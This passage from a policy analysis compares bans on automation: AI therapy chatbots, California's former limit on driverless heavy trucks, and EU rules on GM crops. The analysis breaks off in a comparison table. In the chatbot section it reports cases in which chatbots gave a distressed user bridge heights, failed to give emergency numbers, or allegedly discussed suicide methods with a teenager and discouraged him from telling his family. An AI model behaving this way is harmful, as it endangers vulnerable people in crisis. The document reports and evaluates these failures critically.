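The most serious reports concern young people who died by suicide after using chatbots for a long time. McQue reports that Juliana, the daughter of Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, began using AI chatbots at 13 and died within a year. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

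A lawsuit gives one side's account, and despair may be what leads a teenager to a chatbot in the first place. We therefore can't use these cases to work out how many deaths chatbots cause. They are still good evidence that chatbots have failed people when a competent therapist would have called for help. The best-known cases involve general-purpose chatbots and role-play characters, which most of the therapy bans barely cover.

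Moore and colleagues tested chatbots with invented messages that contained signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions and other conditions (*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, 2025). In one, a user who had just lost a job asked which bridges in New York were over 25 metres tall. A chatbot on a counselling platform expressed sympathy and then gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge. Human therapists who answered the same messages did better than the models, and chatbots marketed for therapy often did worse than general-purpose ones.

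*Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (Pichowicz et al., 2025) reported similar results from a test of 29 chatbots, most of them mental health apps, using messages that suggested a growing risk of suicide. None met the researchers' original standard for an adequate response, and about half failed a more lenient one. Many did not give a correct emergency number.

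Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, and replies to a single scripted message may not show how a chatbot behaves over weeks of conversation. The studies are still evidence against assuming that a therapy label means a safer product. Further evidence comes from Tessa, a specialised chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew in 2023 after it gave users advice on losing weight.

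### What trials of purpose-built systems found

The best evidence for AI therapy comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built and trained on conversations written with clinicians' help. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports on 210 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

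After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waiting group. Dartmouth publicised the first figure as a 51% reduction in symptoms, but people often improve without treatment, and the waiting group improved by more than half as much. Therabot's effect was the difference, about 3.7 points, which is still a worthwhile benefit. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more in the Therabot group.

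The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, not with a human therapist or ChatGPT. People on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which can make any treatment look better. Staff also read the conversations, and stepped in 15 times over participants' safety and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. The result applies to a supervised chatbot, and a commercial app with thousands of users might not have people checking its messages.

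There is less evidence for Ash. Slingshot AI reported that depression and anxiety fell among 305 users over ten weeks, but its study had no control group. Judging from the waiting-list group in Therabot's trial, some of those users would have improved anyway.

DHInsights reports that 47% of Americans live in areas with an official shortage of mental health workers. The federal government often bases this designation on the number of psychiatrists, so it is only a rough guide to the supply of counsellors. Even where therapists are available, many people can't afford one or don't want to see one, and without a chatbot they may get no help.

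### Whether the bans remove the safer product

In a message to Illinois users, Slingshot criticized the bans for removing carefully built products and leaving people with less suitable ones. The criticism is partly right about the law. Regulators can easily identify and fine a company that tests its product as a treatment and describes it honestly, while one that promises only companionship may escape. Nevada's wording even puts systems designed for mental health care at a disadvantage.

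It is much less certain that the banned products are safer than general models. Therabot did well under supervision, but specialised chatbots did poorly in both crisis tests. No large trial has compared a specialised app with an up-to-date general model. The specialised app may have better crisis procedures but may be worse at interpreting unusual messages.

Specialised products also disappear for reasons other than the bans. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, closed its app in June 2025, before the Illinois act took effect. Its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation.

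The effect on users also depends on what they do when an app disappears. Let *a* be the average benefit of the specialised app compared with no help, *c* that of a general chatbot and *t* that of a human therapist. If a share *x* of blocked users switch to a general chatbot, a share *y* find a therapist and the rest get no help, the ban benefits them on average only if

*xc* + *yt* > *a*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app improves a depression score by 3 points, a general chatbot by 1 and a therapist by 5. If 60% of blocked users switch to a general chatbot, 10% find a therapist and the rest get no benefit, the average improvement falls from 3 points to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the ban does harm. If the app instead worsens the score by 1 point, the ban helps. A few disasters may barely change the average, so a state would also have to count suicide attempts and other crises separately.

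Nobody has published good estimates of *x* and *y* for Illinois. Slingshot could survey people who tried to download Ash there and ask what they used instead. A better study would track individuals over time in both Illinois and a neighbouring state without a ban, such as Indiana, and record their use of every kind of chatbot. Comparing Illinois only with its own past would be misleading, because use is rising quickly across the country. Maine and Colorado began enforcing their bans a year after Illinois, which gives researchers two more chances to measure use before and after a ban.

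Researchers could estimate *a* and *c* by randomly assigning people to a specialised app, a current general-purpose chatbot or a waiting list, with staff ready to intervene. Such a trial would need many participants to detect rare harms. About 1,500 people a year die by suicide in Illinois, so a small change due to one app would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in the state's suicide statistics.

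Rhode Island's companion chatbot law may supply some of the missing data. It will require operators to report each year how often their crisis procedures were triggered. A higher count could mean that more people were in danger or that the software was more sensitive, so the counts will be useful only if operators also report how many people used the chatbot and what happened to those it referred for help.

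## Driverless heavy trucks in California

From 2014 until April 2026, California kept autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more off its public roads, even though some of the companies developing them had offices in the state. There was little opportunity for leakage, because police can spot a truck far more easily than a regulator can spot therapy in a private chat. The ban did cause displacement, with companies testing their trucks and launching their first driverless services in Texas and other states. They seem to have moved much less of their research.

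### The weight limit

A 2012 law gave California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the job of regulating autonomous vehicles. The department allowed tests with a driver at the wheel in 2014, and driverless tests and commercial services in 2018. Both times it excluded vehicles whose maximum permitted weight when loaded was over a set limit. A loaded freight truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, far above that limit.

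The DMV originally set the weight limit for safety, because a heavier vehicle does more damage in a collision, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 316* (2023). Drivers' jobs became part of the argument later. The rule was stricter than an ordinary ban on deploying AI in a sector, because it stopped companies from testing heavy autonomous trucks on public roads even with a driver on board. They could test only in simulation, on private tracks or in other states.

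### Three bills to keep a driver in the cab

On 27 January 2023 the DMV held a workshop on whether to lift the limit. The day before, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had introduced AB 316, which would have required a trained human operator in any autonomous vehicle of 10,000 pounds or more. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sponsored the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) reports that the bill would have kept safety drivers in the trucks for at least five years.

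AB 316 was less strict than the rule already in force, which didn't allow the trucks at all. The bill was meant to stop the DMV from letting companies remove the driver once the agency had lifted that ban.

A driver in the cab would take away much of a driverless truck's appeal, whereas a fireman did not do the same to a diesel locomotive's. Research cited in the committee's analysis puts labour at roughly 40% of the cost of trucking and the truck at 16%. A company without drivers saves their wages and can run its trucks for longer, since the legal limits on driving hours exist because people get tired. If each truck worked twice as many hours, the cost of the truck might fall from 16% to 8% of the original total. The total saving would then be about 48%, before paying for the software and remote staff, but most of it would be lost if the truck had to carry a driver.

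The bill passed the Senate 36 to 2 and the Assembly 69 to 4, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2023, saying in his *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023) that the DMV already had enough authority to regulate the trucks and suspend permits. He also told the state's labour agency to consult on how to limit job losses. The head of the California Labor Federation, which had co-sponsored the bill, called the veto shocking and estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state, Fortune (2023) reported. Driverless heavy trucks stayed off the road after the veto because the weight limit remained in force.

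Aguiar-Curry tried again in 2024 with AB 2286. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2286* (2024), the bill would have required the DMV to report on safety and jobs by 2030, or five years after testing began, and the legislature to then hold a hearing. The DMV could have licensed commercial driverless trucks no sooner than a year after that hearing, and only if the legislature and the governor both expressly agreed. This would probably have kept the trucks out until about 2031, and the legislature could have kept them out indefinitely by doing nothing.

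Newsom vetoed this bill too, on 27 September 2024. He wrote in his *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024) that 35 jurisdictions had authorised tests of heavy autonomous vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. His office had suggested several rounds of amendments, but the bill's backers did not accept them.

AB 33, the third bill, covered less freight but more kinds of vehicle. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 33* (2025), it would have banned driverless delivery of goods to homes, or to businesses for use or retail sale, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. It had no weight threshold, so it would have applied to small driverless delivery vans that were already legal. It might not have applied to trucks running between two freight depots, which is the easiest service to automate. The Assembly passed it by 57 votes to 7, but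 a senator had it moved to the inactive file on 9 September 2025, before the full Senate voted on it, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025).

### The rules of April 2026

The DMV published draft rules in August 2024, proposed them formally in April 2025 and revised them that December. It adopted them on 28 April 2026, ending the weight limit. The 2024 draft would have restricted heavy trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more. The looser final version allows driverless trucks on set routes that are legal for their size, but bars them from local roads with limits of 25 or less unless they are on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses. Driverless trucks still may not do household removals or carry oversize loads, hazardous materials or bulk liquids.

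A company needs a separate permit for each of three stages, which it must complete in turn: testing with a driver at the wheel, driverless testing, and commercial service. Each testing stage requires 500,000 miles, of which up to 400,000 may be driven in other states. The law firm Covington (2026) puts the total before commercial driverless service at one million miles, including 200,000 in California. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV reviews the substance of the safety case and may bring in outside experts.

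A company should be able to complete the 100,000 miles in California quickly. Fresno and Los Angeles are about 220 miles apart, so ten trucks each making one round trip a day would cover that distance in just over three weeks. The review of the safety case is therefore more likely to determine how soon the company can remove its drivers.

Aurora and Kodiak, two developers of self-driving trucks, received the first permits in August 2026. Both permits require a safety driver. By late September, Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles for DTL Transport, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026). Lockridge's *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (2026) quotes Kodiak's chief executive calling the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation".

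The Teamsters sued the DMV a few days before it issued the permits. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the union wants the rules repealed. The union says the department avoided a legal duty to study the rules' economic effects and gave too little thought to the danger to other road users. The DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) said the rules were "unlikely to eliminate jobs in California". *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the union says around 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs.

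Neither forecast is reliable, but the DMV's is harder to believe over the long run. Companies want driverless trucks largely to save on drivers' wages. Even a study by the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed AB 316, estimated that full adoption could put about 461,000 long-haul drivers' jobs at risk, apparently nationwide. The group expected the layoffs to be slow and thought drivers could move to short-distance work. That would be difficult for the many long-haul drivers who live in rural areas, far from the city depots where short trips start.

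The trucks' future in California also depends on politics. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. In *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, DiFeliciantonio (2026) notes that the next governor will have to balance the union's concerns against a tech industry priority. Covington says leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

### Where the companies tested and launched

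Kodiak began carrying freight in Texas in 2019, with safety drivers. In January 2025 it started a commercial driverless service there on private roads in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region. Aurora launched a driverless service on public highways between Dallas and Houston that May, according to *自动驾驶卡车获准在加州高速公路测试 两大公司率先获批* (铅笔如有神助, 2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Within weeks Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, though it said the software still did all the driving. Because the observer still had to be paid, the launch was better evidence that the software worked than that it saved money.

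Aurora later added routes from Fort Worth to El Paso, from both cities to Phoenix, and from Laredo to Dallas. Phoenix is the last big city on Interstate 10 before California, so Los Angeles would have been an obvious next stop.

Kodiak also runs trucks on highways, including between Dallas and Houston, but as of September 2026 it had not started driverless long-haul service. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that the company called its safety case 93% complete and planned to launch the service by the end of the year. The percentage measures how much of its own preparation the company has finished, not how safe the trucks are.

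Kodiak has an office in Mountain View and ran its first Californian test trucks mainly near there, so the ban had evidently not driven it out of the state. Aurora's case is less clear. The Chinese summary places both companies' headquarters in California, but Aurora's is in Pittsburgh, so its having engineers outside California would not show that the state's rule pushed research away.

The DMV described the same split between testing and research when it opened the roads to light goods vehicles in 2019. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, it said the existing rules had "forced" some manufacturers to move their testing to other states, and it referred to companies "located in California" that were running tests and pilot programmes elsewhere. The department was arguing for a rule change and was probably repeating what companies had told it, so its account is not independent evidence. But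 the account is plausible, because engineers can study a truck's recorded data without being where the truck is tested.

Testing brings some local jobs, because safety drivers, mechanics and depot staff have to work near the trucks. Aurora, for example, has a truck facility in Houston. Jobs like these are probably most of the ones California lost. Counts of each company's engineers by state since before the Texas launches would be much better evidence than office addresses, because a company can keep its old office while doing all its new hiring in Dallas.

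### Why Texas

California's ban can explain why companies didn't test there, but not why they chose Texas over dozens of other places that allowed testing. Texas law has permitted vehicles without a human driver since 2017. Trucking Dive reports that the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, calls the southern United States a top area for expansion because of its state rules. The association lobbies for lenient rules, so it has a reason to credit them, but they do matter to a company that wants to remove the driver.

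Weather probably mattered too. Kodiak's first deployment outside the Sun Belt, the warm southern part of the country, was a programme in Ohio and Indiana, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Snow and ice are good reasons to choose Texas over Ohio, but they don't explain avoiding California's Central Valley. Freight volume doesn't explain the choice either, because although Dallas to Houston is a busy route, California has the country's largest container ports and is one of its biggest freight markets. Texas's long, straight highways may have given it a slight advantage, since a truck from Fresno to Los Angeles has to cross mountains.

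The best evidence that the ban made a difference is how quickly companies turned to California after it ended. Aurora and Kodiak applied for permits within weeks or months, and Kodiak was carrying freight in the state by September. California's weather, roads and freight had not improved in the meantime, so the end of the ban is the likeliest explanation. Both companies kept their Texas operations, however, and would probably have built up much of that business even if California had allowed testing all along.

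The ban therefore delayed the trucks' arrival in California by years. The state issued its first road-testing permits about seven years after Kodiak's first freight runs in Texas, a gap long enough to count as durable slowing. The gap in driverless commercial service began only in 2025 and is still growing, because no company has a permit for such a service in California.

The ban is much less likely to have slowed the technology as a whole. Companies had plenty of other roads to test on and could keep writing software in California. They may have lost some time because their engineers were far from the trucks, which would explain why Kodiak started testing near its office as soon as it could. But developing a driverless vehicle is hard even where testing is legal. The number of companies with permits to test light vehicles in California, which the ban didn't cover, fell from about 60 in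 2019 to 31 in 2025. If the same number of truck developers had given up, people could easily have blamed the ban.

### The evidence on safety

According to the committee's analysis of AB 316, 83% of people who die in crashes with large trucks are not in the truck. In 63% of large trucks' fatal crashes, the critical event was another vehicle, a person, an animal or an object in the truck's lane or entering it. Software could brake faster than a person in these crashes. In another 23%, the critical event was the truck's own movement or loss of control, and software could prevent some of these crashes because it never gets tired.

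But a truck with a driver can also brake automatically. The committee cites a federal study which found that automatic emergency braking reduced crashes with injuries by 54%. Driverless trucks should therefore be compared with human drivers who have modern safety equipment. A driverless truck could be safer than today's average driver but less safe than a driver with that equipment.

Much of the unions' evidence came from driverless cars. San Francisco officials listed 92 incidents in seven months, including cars that blocked traffic or emergency vehicles. The Labor Federation argued that an 80,000-pound truck would be far worse, because first responders can't easily move it and sudden braking on a freeway could kill many people. Supporters also pointed to Cruise, a robotaxi company whose car drove over a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 after another vehicle hit her. The DMV suspended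 Cruise's permit about three weeks later, after learning that the company had not shown it the whole video of the crash.

These incidents are evidence that the DMV used to supervise companies too loosely, but they are weak evidence of how well a truck drives on a highway, which has fewer pedestrians and junctions than a city street. The department had let companies certify for themselves that their vehicles could obey traffic law, and had let Cruise expand despite repeated breakdowns. The 2026 rules fix part of this by requiring a safety case and letting the department restrict a company's fleet, routes or hours without suspending its whole permit.

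Even a million miles of testing reveals little about rare, severe crashes. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet were exactly as safe, its chance of driving *m* million miles without a death would be about

*e*^(−*m*/100).

A fleet as safe as the average driver would have a 99% chance of driving one million miles without causing a death, so a clean record over that distance would be almost no evidence of safety. The chance falls to 5% only at about 300 million miles. Injuries are more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles, but the same fleet would still have a 46% chance of driving a million miles without causing one. These averages include cars, and a proper test would use figures for trucks on similar highways. That test would still need far more driving than California requires, so the DMV also has to rely on the safety case and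 on reports of less serious failures.

### Which reports followed the trucks to Texas

California's old rules required companies with testing permits to report collisions within ten days. They also had to report disengagements each year, which were times when the automated system failed or a driver had to take over. Heavy trucks couldn't get a permit, so the ban also kept the state from collecting these reports about them.

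Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes anywhere in the country, including outside California. But the federal order does not require them to report how many miles their vehicles drove. Ten crashes would be alarming after 100,000 miles and much less so after ten million, so crash reports alone can't show whether a fleet is safe. A disengagement that doesn't lead to a crash may not appear in the federal data.

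California's own reports had gaps, so we shouldn't exaggerate what it lost. Companies that had moved from testing to commercial service no longer had to report disengagements, and some companies also didn't report when a remote operator took over a driverless car. Newsom's veto of AB 2286 also blocked a requirement to report crashes and disengagements involving heavy vehicles.

The 2026 rules recover some of the missing data. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company that wants to count miles from Texas towards its first driverless permit must give the DMV the kinds of reports that California requires for its own roads. The company must report miles driven, system failures and their causes, and hard braking, and must submit copies of the crash reports it sent to the federal regulator. A company that refuses would have to drive all 500,000 miles in California, so most will probably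 hand over the data.

The arrangement mainly covers the year before a company applies for a permit, and it affects only companies that want to enter California. Once a company has its permit, it must report collisions to the DMV only if they happen in the state. If the federal government withdrew its order, California would still receive the same crash reports for its own roads, but its rules would not require a report of a crash in Texas.

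## Genetically modified crops in Europe

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered directly, often by inserting a gene from another species. A common example is maize that produces its own insecticide. Farmers have grown GM crops commercially on a large scale since 1996. The European Union (EU) has never banned them outright, but since 1998 it has let its own farmers plant hardly any.

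The EU's rules on genetically modified crops restrict a product rather than an occupation, so they offer no lessons about licensing or wages. They are useful here because they have lasted more than 25 years and researchers have studied what has happened to plant science since. Plant breeders have to test new varieties outdoors, and EU law also requires permission for that, so the rules restricted research as well as farming, much as California's weight limit stopped truck developers from testing on the state's roads.

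### From a halt on approvals to national opt-outs

Europe was an early leader in GM crops. In the early 1990s, Belgium, France and the United Kingdom were among the five countries that accounted for nearly 95% of the GM crops released, according to the United Nations agency for intellectual property (WIPO, 2019). Public opinion then turned against these crops. *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (Mitchell, 2003) reports that the EU approved a GM crop for planting in October 1998 but no others over the next four and a half years. The European Commission, the EU's executive, and five member states held up new approvals until 2004. This was a de facto moratorium, because no law forbade approval. MON 810, an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved earlier in 1998, stayed legal.

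A 2001 directive and a 2003 regulation replaced the halt with a strict approval process. A company must submit evidence on how it changed the plant's DNA, how the plant's composition compares with that of an ordinary variety, and whether the plant could be toxic or cause allergies (Allmark 2025, *When Law Governs Science*). If the company wants farmers to plant the crop, it must also assess the risk to the environment. The European Food Safety Authority, a scientific agency, reviews the evidence before the Commission and national governments decide.

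Since 2015, EU law has also allowed member states to forbid the planting of a GM crop that the EU has approved. By October of that year, 16 countries and four regions had decided to do so, according to *Failing to support GM crops single most damaging element for growth* (India Environment Portal, 2015), an interview with the industry association EuropaBio. EuropaBio called the law a "licence to ban".

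### How little European farmers grow

Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, reports that EU farmers planted 120,990 hectares of GM crops in 2018, about 95% of it in Spain and the rest in Portugal. That was 0.06% of the 191.7 million hectares planted worldwide. Allmark's more recent figures are under 100,000 hectares in the EU and 206.3 million worldwide. In the United States, GM varieties cover 94% of maize land and 96% of soybean land. GM crops in Europe are the clearest example of durable slowing among the six cases because the difference is so large and has lasted so long.

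The law is only part of the reason for the difference. Ichim counts 11 EU countries that chose to keep cultivation legal, yet farmers in only two of them were still growing GM maize in 2018. Farmers in Romania, the Czech Republic and Slovakia had given it up voluntarily. MON 810 protects maize against certain caterpillars, so it isn't worth buying where they do little damage. But European farmers had no other GM crop to choose, largely because of the approval process.

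### Imports of the same crops

By 2018 the EU had approved GM crops 99 times for food and 100 times for animal feed, but only three times for cultivation, according to Ichim. The EU therefore deliberately permits leakage on a large scale. A Danish pig farmer, for example, may buy GM soya from Brazil that a farmer in France may not grow.

Shoppers seldom notice these imports. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* (Lucht, 2015) explains that EU law requires a label on food made from GM plants, even if no trace of the modification remains, and that shops in most EU countries sell almost no food with such a label. The requirement does not cover meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed. The Commission once proposed letting countries restrict imports as they can restrict cultivation, but the European Parliament rejected this.

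Imports also weaken one explanation for Europe's restrictions. The economist Ian Sheldon, cited by WIPO, suggested that European farmers saw them as a way to keep out foreign crops, but the restrictions did not keep out foreign soya. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman have another theory, that Europe's chemical companies wanted to protect their pesticide sales from competitors' GM seeds. This is plausible for some companies, but the German chemical company BASF spent years developing GM crops for European farmers.

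### Supporters' reasons and the safety evidence

Lucht traces the strict rules partly to food scares, including mad cow disease and dioxin contamination, which had made Europeans distrust official assurances about food. The EU also follows the precautionary principle, which lets regulators restrict a product before anyone has proved it harmful. Labels were meant to let consumers choose.

Other reasons have little to do with whether the food is safe. A report for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament examines how GM crops affected farming in countries that adopted them. It discusses the growing power of a few seed companies, herbicide use, the spread of weeds and insects that survive the treatments, and farmers' loss of choice over seeds.

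The evidence on food safety favours GM crops. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, in *Risk appropriate science based innovation regulations*, write that there is a global scientific consensus that these products are safe. They are strong critics of precautionary rules, but the EU's experience gives no reason to disagree. According to a Commission report described in Environment Daily's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004), field trials had shown nothing unusual. That is only modest evidence, since trials are small and short.

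The effects on farming are more mixed. WIPO cites a review by Klümper and Qaim which found that GM crops raised yields by 22% on average and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%. An average like this can combine opposite effects. Insect-resistant maize replaces some spraying, while farmers plant herbicide-tolerant soya so that they can spray the whole field. Weeds that become resistant to the herbicide are therefore a legitimate concern, even if the soya is safe to eat. That is a reason to restrict particular crops or herbicides, but Europe's approval process covers every GM plant. Importing the soya also does nothing to reduce spraying in Brazil.

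### The fall in field trials

A company or university must notify a national authority before it grows an experimental GM plant outdoors in the EU. Ichim's counts of these notifications are the best long record of how research changed:

| Period | Notifications of GM field trials | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1991 to 2001 | 1,687 | about 165 |
| Late 2002 to 2018 | 868 | about 50 |
| 2014 to 2018 only | about 50 | about 10 |

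The number of GM crop field trials in the EU fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, during the halt on approvals. Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table* reports that a study for the Commission attributed the cancelled projects to unclear rules and an uncertain market. Researchers expected a surge once the new laws were in place, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, but at first the decline continued in most member states.

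Trials partly recovered later in the decade, then fell again from 2010. Ichim puts this second fall at 89% over eight years, which implies roughly 90 notifications a year before it. The same directive was in force before and after 2010, so a change in the trial rules can't explain the timing. Ichim also blames hostile activists, some of whom destroyed trial plots. Companies may have given up hope of approval, too. Of 2,555 notifications since 1991, only three led to a crop that European farmers could legally plant, although many of the trials were purely scientific.

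Allmark describes American field trials as consistent over the same period. An exact comparison is difficult because developers need not declare plants that a country has exempted from its GM rules. Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues (2024) had this problem when they compiled trials from 2022 and 2023 for *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops*, and could get only incomplete American data. They had better records for Europe, where they counted 31 trials in the EU, Iceland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

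Some trials of GM crops stopped for political reasons, even though they were legal. France has had none since 2013, though no French law prohibits them. Germany's ended in 2017, which Ricroch and colleagues attribute to a government opposed to GM crops. In Italy, public funding for the research stopped.

### Where the research went

Multinational companies ran 65% of EU field trials in the years up to 2003, according to CORDIS, and they could easily work elsewhere. The best-known example is BASF, which announced in January 2012 that it would move its plant science headquarters from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. It also stopped developing crops meant only for European farmers, including potatoes resistant to late blight.

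eFeedLink (2012) reports that BASF planned to cut staff at Limburgerhof from 157 to 11 and to close sites in Gatersleben, Germany, and Svalöv, Sweden, with the loss of 63 more jobs. These cuts add up to 209 posts, but the company expected a loss of only 140 in Europe, presumably because some posts moved to its other European sites. The next month BASF (2012) announced a $33 million expansion of its research facilities in North Carolina.

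Potato Business' *BASF to concentrate plant biotechnology activities on main markets in America* reports that BASF kept research centres in Ghent and Berlin as well as Raleigh. Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe* is therefore only partly right that BASF moved its biotechnology research to the United States. The division had also worked in North Carolina since 1998, and its main customers were in the Americas.

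Still, the European regime clearly contributed. Peter Eckes, who ran the division, said neither the political climate nor the regulations suggested GM plants could succeed commercially in Europe, according to ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012). His statement is good evidence that BASF would have kept more jobs in Europe under looser rules, but much weaker evidence of the effect of the rules alone, because BASF also cited a lack of public acceptance, and approval would not have made shoppers buy the potatoes.

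According to a US Department of Agriculture report cited by WIPO, many European firms had moved research to places such as the United States, and others had switched from crops to medicines and biofuels. Florimond Desprez, a French seed company, is a partner in the Argentine venture that developed HB4, a drought-tolerant wheat. Several countries outside the EU have approved HB4 for planting, but nobody sells it in Europe.

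Universities seem to have moved less research abroad than companies. Ricroch and colleagues mention French researchers who had to run trials in Britain or Argentina, but they found no general trend of European laboratories moving trials to more permissive countries. They concluded that most laboratories had either not run trials or not yet published the results. Their search covered only 33 articles, all on gene editing, so it could easily have missed trials, especially by companies, which often don't publish. If the finding is right, Europe's rules pushed much corporate research abroad but prevented a good deal of academic testing altogether.

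### Separating the rules from other causes

Patents are another measure of research. WIPO shows that the United States' and Europe's shares of plant biotechnology patents rose roughly together until 1997, when American filings began to grow faster. This was a year before the moratorium on approvals, although companies may already have expected difficulties. WIPO says it is hard to tell conclusively whether the moratorium caused the gap.

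Graff, Zilberman and Alan Bennett tried to identify the effect of regulation more directly in a 2009 study, described in UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*. They traced the history of 558 innovations meant to improve the product itself, for example by making it more nutritious or slower to ripen. They also surveyed 49 that developers expected to complete by 2015. Innovation levelled off around 1998 and then declined. Technical difficulty alone might have slowed progress at any time, and the researchers thought Europe's halt on approvals was the most likely cause. Insect resistance and herbicide tolerance, which benefit farmers more directly, had reached the market relatively quickly.

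The timing suggests that the halt led companies to drop these products, but the study has no comparison group unaffected by the halt. Consumers were turning against GM food in the same years, so companies might have dropped these products even if regulators had approved them. Insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant crops are a poor comparison, because farmers were already growing them before 1998. A biotechnology industry group also paid for part of the study.

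The study complicates any comparison between Europe and America. If American developers also dropped projects because they could not sell the crops in Europe, the gap in research between the two understates the damage worldwide. Relocation makes the gap overstate the damage, because a laboratory that moves from Germany to North Carolina widens the gap even though its research continues.

A better test would also include medicine, where European scientists use many of the same genetic techniques but face no comparable dispute. If the crop rules were the only cause of Europe's lag in crops, Europe should have kept up in medicine. But a commentary in European Business Review reports that Europe also trails the United States and China in patents on gene editing for health. It attributes this to both the GM dispute and a reluctance to file patents. This suggests that some of Europe's lag in crops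 would have occurred under any rules.

### Gene editing under a law from 2001

In 2012 researchers described CRISPR, a technique for changing DNA at a chosen point. It can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species, so most plant scientists expected the GM rules not to apply to edited crops. The 2001 directive already exempted older ways of causing mutations, in which breeders treat seeds with chemicals or radiation and pick out useful mutants.

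On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record, so gene-edited plants needed the same approval as other GM crops. Johnathan Napier, a British crop scientist quoted in SCI's *Shock ruling on gene editing*, objected that plants treated with chemicals can have thousands or even millions of mutations and stay exempt, while a plant with a single edited mutation is not exempt. The objection is reasonable, but the number of mutations is a poor measure of risk because one deliberate change can matter more than many random ones.

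*Breeding companies are relocating outside the EU*, from Wageningen University in the Netherlands, reported soon afterwards that clients were withdrawing research assignments and that companies had decided to move research abroad. The university had an interest in looser rules, and it gave early reports without a count of cases.

The law took almost eight years to change. The Commission proposed new rules in July 2023, four months after the British Parliament, no longer bound by EU law, passed its own act easing the rules on edited plants. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2025, and the European Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) identifies the new law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1388. It will apply from 2028, ten years after the ruling.

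The regulation divides plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), the EU will treat these like conventional plants once regulators have checked that they qualify. Plants with more complex changes are NGT-2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. At Parliament's request, a plant engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide cannot be NGT-1, which addresses some of the environmental objections to GM crops.

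Inf'OGM (2026), a French publication critical of GM crops, says the law deregulates the vast majority of the new products companies have announced. Ricroch and colleagues' data support this, since the edited plants in all the recent European trials they found would count as NGT-1. Developers may have avoided more complex edits because they expected stricter rules for them.

Organic farmers cannot use plants from either category, and member states may still forbid the planting of NGT-2 crops, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. The regulation does not cover edited farm animals or microorganisms. Crops with genes from unrelated species also remain under the old rules, so European farmers still can't plant the GM soya they feed to their animals.

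## When a ban holds and when it fails

Texas and South Carolina both barred software from work that the state reserves for a licensed profession. The Texas ban on Quicken Family Lawyer lasted less than six months, while South Carolina's ban on prescribing lenses from an online eye test alone has lasted more than ten years. The two bans differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered, but the other four cases narrow down the possibilities.

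| Case | How long it lasted | Can officials see the forbidden act? | Does the output need a licensed signature? | Do users have another route? | Who pays | Who defends it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firemen on diesels | 27 years in full, partly for decades more | Yes | No | No | Railroads | Firemen's union | Arbitration, then attrition |
| Legal software in Texas | Under 6 months | In shops, but not by post | No | Yes, mail order | Parsons and people who want a cheap will | A state committee; the State Bar stayed neutral | Legislature exempted software |
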